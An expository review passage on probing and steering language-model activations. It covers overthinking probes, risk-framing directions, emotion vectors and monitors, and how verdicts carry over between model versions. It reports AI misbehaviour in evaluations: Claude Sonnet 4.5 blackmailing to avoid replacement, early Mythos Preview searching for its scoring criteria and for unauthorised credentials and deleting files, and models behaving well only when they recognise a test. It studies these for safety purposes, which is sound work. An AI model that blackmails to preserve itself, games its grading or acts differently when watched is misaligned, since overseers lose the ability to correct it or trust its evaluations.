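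Liu trained a probe on the last token of finished answers to separate overthinking from other errors. It was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger group, and had an AUROC of 0.672. The abstract describes 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, but the results section reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. The signal survived controls for answer length and repeated questions. Liu did not test a classifier that reads only the text, so the probe may have relied on wording. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

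At the end of the question, before the model began answering, balanced accuracy was only 54.4%. Much of the signal therefore appears during the answer, which may be too late for a push to help.

Liu tried steering with mean differences, probe weights and combinations of several directions on 1,273 new questions. The table includes the main results and two other interventions.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | *p* |
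|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for the detected type of error, strength 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| The same, strength 3 | +0.2 | 0.95 |
| Overthinking probe, layer 17, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| The same, strength 3 | −3.8 | 0.01 |
| Direction shared by all types of error, strength 1.5 | −12.1 | < 0.001 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 0.01 |
| Small nonlinear network | +2.8 | 0.025 |

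None of the 29 steering configurations raised accuracy significantly, and seven lowered it. Weak steering alone does not explain this, because the first configuration in the table corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong. About two thirds of the answers were right before steering, so roughly 11 per 100 went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. Some answers would have changed without steering, since the model samples its words at random. The probe's confidence in an answer did not predict whether steering would help (*r* = −0.002).

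For the same push, the 90% interval ran from −2.4 to +2.0 points, so a benefit of more than 2.5 points is unlikely. Liu also calculates that if the true effect were 2.5 points or more, the probability of all 29 results being near zero would be below 10<sup>−15</sup>. That calculation is unconvincing because the configurations share questions and have related directions, and several results were not near zero.

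The erasure result is the main evidence that the model relies on the direction. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing it cost 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +3.3. This is weaker evidence than it looks:

- One direction out of 11 would come last by chance one time in 11.
- A random direction usually contains very little of an activation, so a fairer control would erase directions along which activations vary as much.
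- Accuracy after erasure was 63.5%, only half a point below the lowest of Liu's runs without any intervention.
- Liu sometimes calls the method LEACE, but it is the simple projection without centring. A variant that adjusted for variation within groups cost 2.1 points, which was not significant.

### Is the signal entangled with the computation?

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking signal shares its direction with the computation that produces answers. To measure the overlap, Liu took the mean difference between correct answers and each of three types of error, and averaged the three to get a shared direction *s* of length one. The specificity of a direction *v* is the share of its squared length that lies outside *s*:

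$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lVert v - (v \cdot s)\,s \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

For overthinking this was 0.119, which means the two directions were only about 20° apart. Pushing along the shared direction did more damage than any other intervention, so a push aimed at overthinking may also disturb the reasoning behind correct answers.

The refusal direction, which did steer the same model in a control experiment, had a specificity of 0.999. Comparing this with the overthinking direction's score exaggerates the difference, because the average that defines *s* includes the overthinking direction but not the refusal direction. Even three error directions at right angles to one another would each score only 0.67. When Liu included refusal in the average, the scores were 0.335 for overthinking and 0.851 for refusal.

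Liu acknowledges that the data fit another explanation equally well, in which the direction is a necessary part of correct reasoning. Overlap between the groups may also contribute. Even if each overthinking activation moves by the difference between the two averages, only 58% end up closer to the average for correct answers.

The nonlinear network in the table can push different activations in different directions. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, which suggests that the information is usable but that pushing in one fixed direction is too crude. Training the same network on shuffled labels would test whether the gain depends on the information. A majority vote over ten answers gained 7.4 points but used ten times the compute.

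The signal is readable but weak, and the fixed pushes Liu tested do not correct these errors. The model may well rely on the direction, but confirming this would require a centred erasure with better controls.

### Paper losses and realised losses

People tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have realised. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a mean difference at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a realised outcome and the other a paper one. The realised prompt had the higher reading in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of the pairs they later used to test behaviour.

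They then steered the model while it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and rated its appetite for risk from 1 to 5. Positive steering strengths push towards "realised".

| Strength | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 |

Bets rose slightly whichever way the steering pushed, so it probably just disturbed the model. The median change was zero at every steering strength. Walsh and Barkett conclude that the direction does not reliably control risk-taking.

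The risk ratings fit that conclusion less well, because they fall steadily as the steering moves from "paper" to "realised", as they would in people after a loss. But the total drop is only 0.17 points, which is hard to tell from chance without confidence intervals. The study steered only the last token at one layer and did not test ablation, so the model may still use the distinction in some other way.

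It is also unclear whether Gemma's choices depend on the distinction. Within matched pairs, the difference in reading hardly correlated with the difference in bet (*r* = 0.07). When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label outcomes as realised or paper, it was right 52% of the time, although some of those prompts repeated their instructions by mistake. Before steering, a researcher should check that the behaviour changes when a change in the text alters the feature, because otherwise the feature has no effect on that behaviour for ablation to remove.

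### What each use requires

A monitor must detect the feature reliably in the kind of text it will be used on, but the feature doesn't need to drive behaviour. The medical signal meets this standard modestly. Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct, and its AUROC on new questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities. Dropping the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points.

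The rate of false alarms matters more when the target is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains deception, and a monitor flags 80% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the others. Among 100,000 transcripts, it flags 80 deceptive ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 7% of its alarms are correct.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a monitor that flagged training transcripts on which features for concepts such as deception were more active than on 99% of a reference set. Anthropic used a language model to group the flagged transcripts, then discarded groups in which the model being trained was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score.

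An intervention needs a large enough effect at a strength where side effects are tolerable. The model doesn't have to use the direction in ordinary runs, but the researcher has to measure the sign of the effect instead of inferring it from the feature's label. For example, in one transcript an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had not been given. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" strongly reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue. Steering against the feature also reduced it, but in those runs the model did not consider searching and worked on the task by ordinary means. A developer who looked only at the rate of credential searches would miss the refusals.

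Claiming that a feature explains a behaviour requires the most evidence, because the claim is about what the model does without any intervention. The feature should vary with the behaviour in ordinary runs, and removing it should change the behaviour. Both checks are needed even if steering with the feature changes the behaviour.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) combined reading and steering in a deployed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. Each emotion's vector was the average activation on its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They also removed directions that varied strongly in neutral text, to reduce confounds.

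They then had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities with a higher reading for "blissful" tended to score higher (*r* = 0.71), and those with a higher reading for "hostile" tended to score lower (*r* = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" on an activity's words raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's reading and the model's preferences predicted the effect of steering with that emotion (*r* = 0.85).

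This success is consistent with the many cases in which probe accuracy failed to predict steering, because the predictor here was how closely a reading followed the model's choices, rather than how accurately it identified an emotion. Researchers can run the same check before steering by correlating a probe's readings with the behaviour on ordinary prompts.

Sofroniew and colleagues also placed the model in a fictional company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. A push of only 5% of the typical activation length had large effects.

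| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The reading for "desperate" was also higher on versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail when the model was not steered. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. Steering away from "desperate" resembles ablation, but subtracting a fixed amount can push the reading below its natural range. The fall to 0% therefore does not show how much of the original 22% depended on the feature.

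### Steering against awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its test results will not predict its behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment with 100 prompts designed to elicit misbehaviour. Without steering, more than 80% of the model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then steered the model by subtracting vectors related to awareness of being tested. All of these vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Steering with ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour.

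The effect depended on the scenario, and misbehaviour stayed at zero in tests involving financial crime. The vectors may also have contained something related to ethics, although Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts used to build them did not mention good or bad conduct.

Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

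For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a better-matched control. Like the test-awareness vectors, the control vectors were mean differences, but they came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Subtracting the test-awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. The control vectors had smaller or non-significant effects.

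### Renewing the verdict for each version

After training a model on large amounts of text, developers train it on conversations and tasks, a stage called post-training. When Anthropic tried to explain how Mythos Preview's misbehaviour had changed during post-training, it found that the causal effects of individual features had often changed too. Anthropic therefore could not tell from a rise in a feature's activation how behaviour would change. It also found no clear correlation between a feature's steering effect and the change in its activation.

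Readings can be more stable than effects. In Sonnet 4.5, emotion readings from before and after post-training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Similarly, Xun's study of training found that the steering effect of readable targets did not grow with their readability.

Further training can change how the later layers respond to a direction without changing the probe's accuracy. Pushing the activations along that direction may then suppress the behaviour it used to promote.

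Training can also change the result of steering without changing the direction's effect on the log-odds. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds of misbehaving. If the log-odds start at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 73%. If further training lowers the starting log-odds to −5, the same steering raises the probability from 0.7% to only 12%. This may partly explain why the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive than the final one to steering against awareness of being tested. Comparing log-odds between versions separates a change in the direction's effect from a change in the starting log-odds, provided the behaviour is common enough to measure in both.

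A verdict may not carry over to another behaviour either. In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating on programming tests. In Mythos Preview, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because the model deliberated less. Both the model and the behaviour differ, so either difference could explain the reversal.

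Published results may not apply to the released model. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail experiments on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos Preview also used early versions.

For a new version of a model, the researcher should first run the old probe on labelled examples and refit it if its score has dropped. A monitor may need only this and a new alarm threshold. An intervention also needs a new steering curve with a coherence check, and an explanation needs the ablation repeated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 follows this practice, with new activation monitoring and new steering against the model's awareness of being tested. It adds steering against the model's awareness of being graded, and this steering changed how Mythos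 5 communicated in coding tasks.
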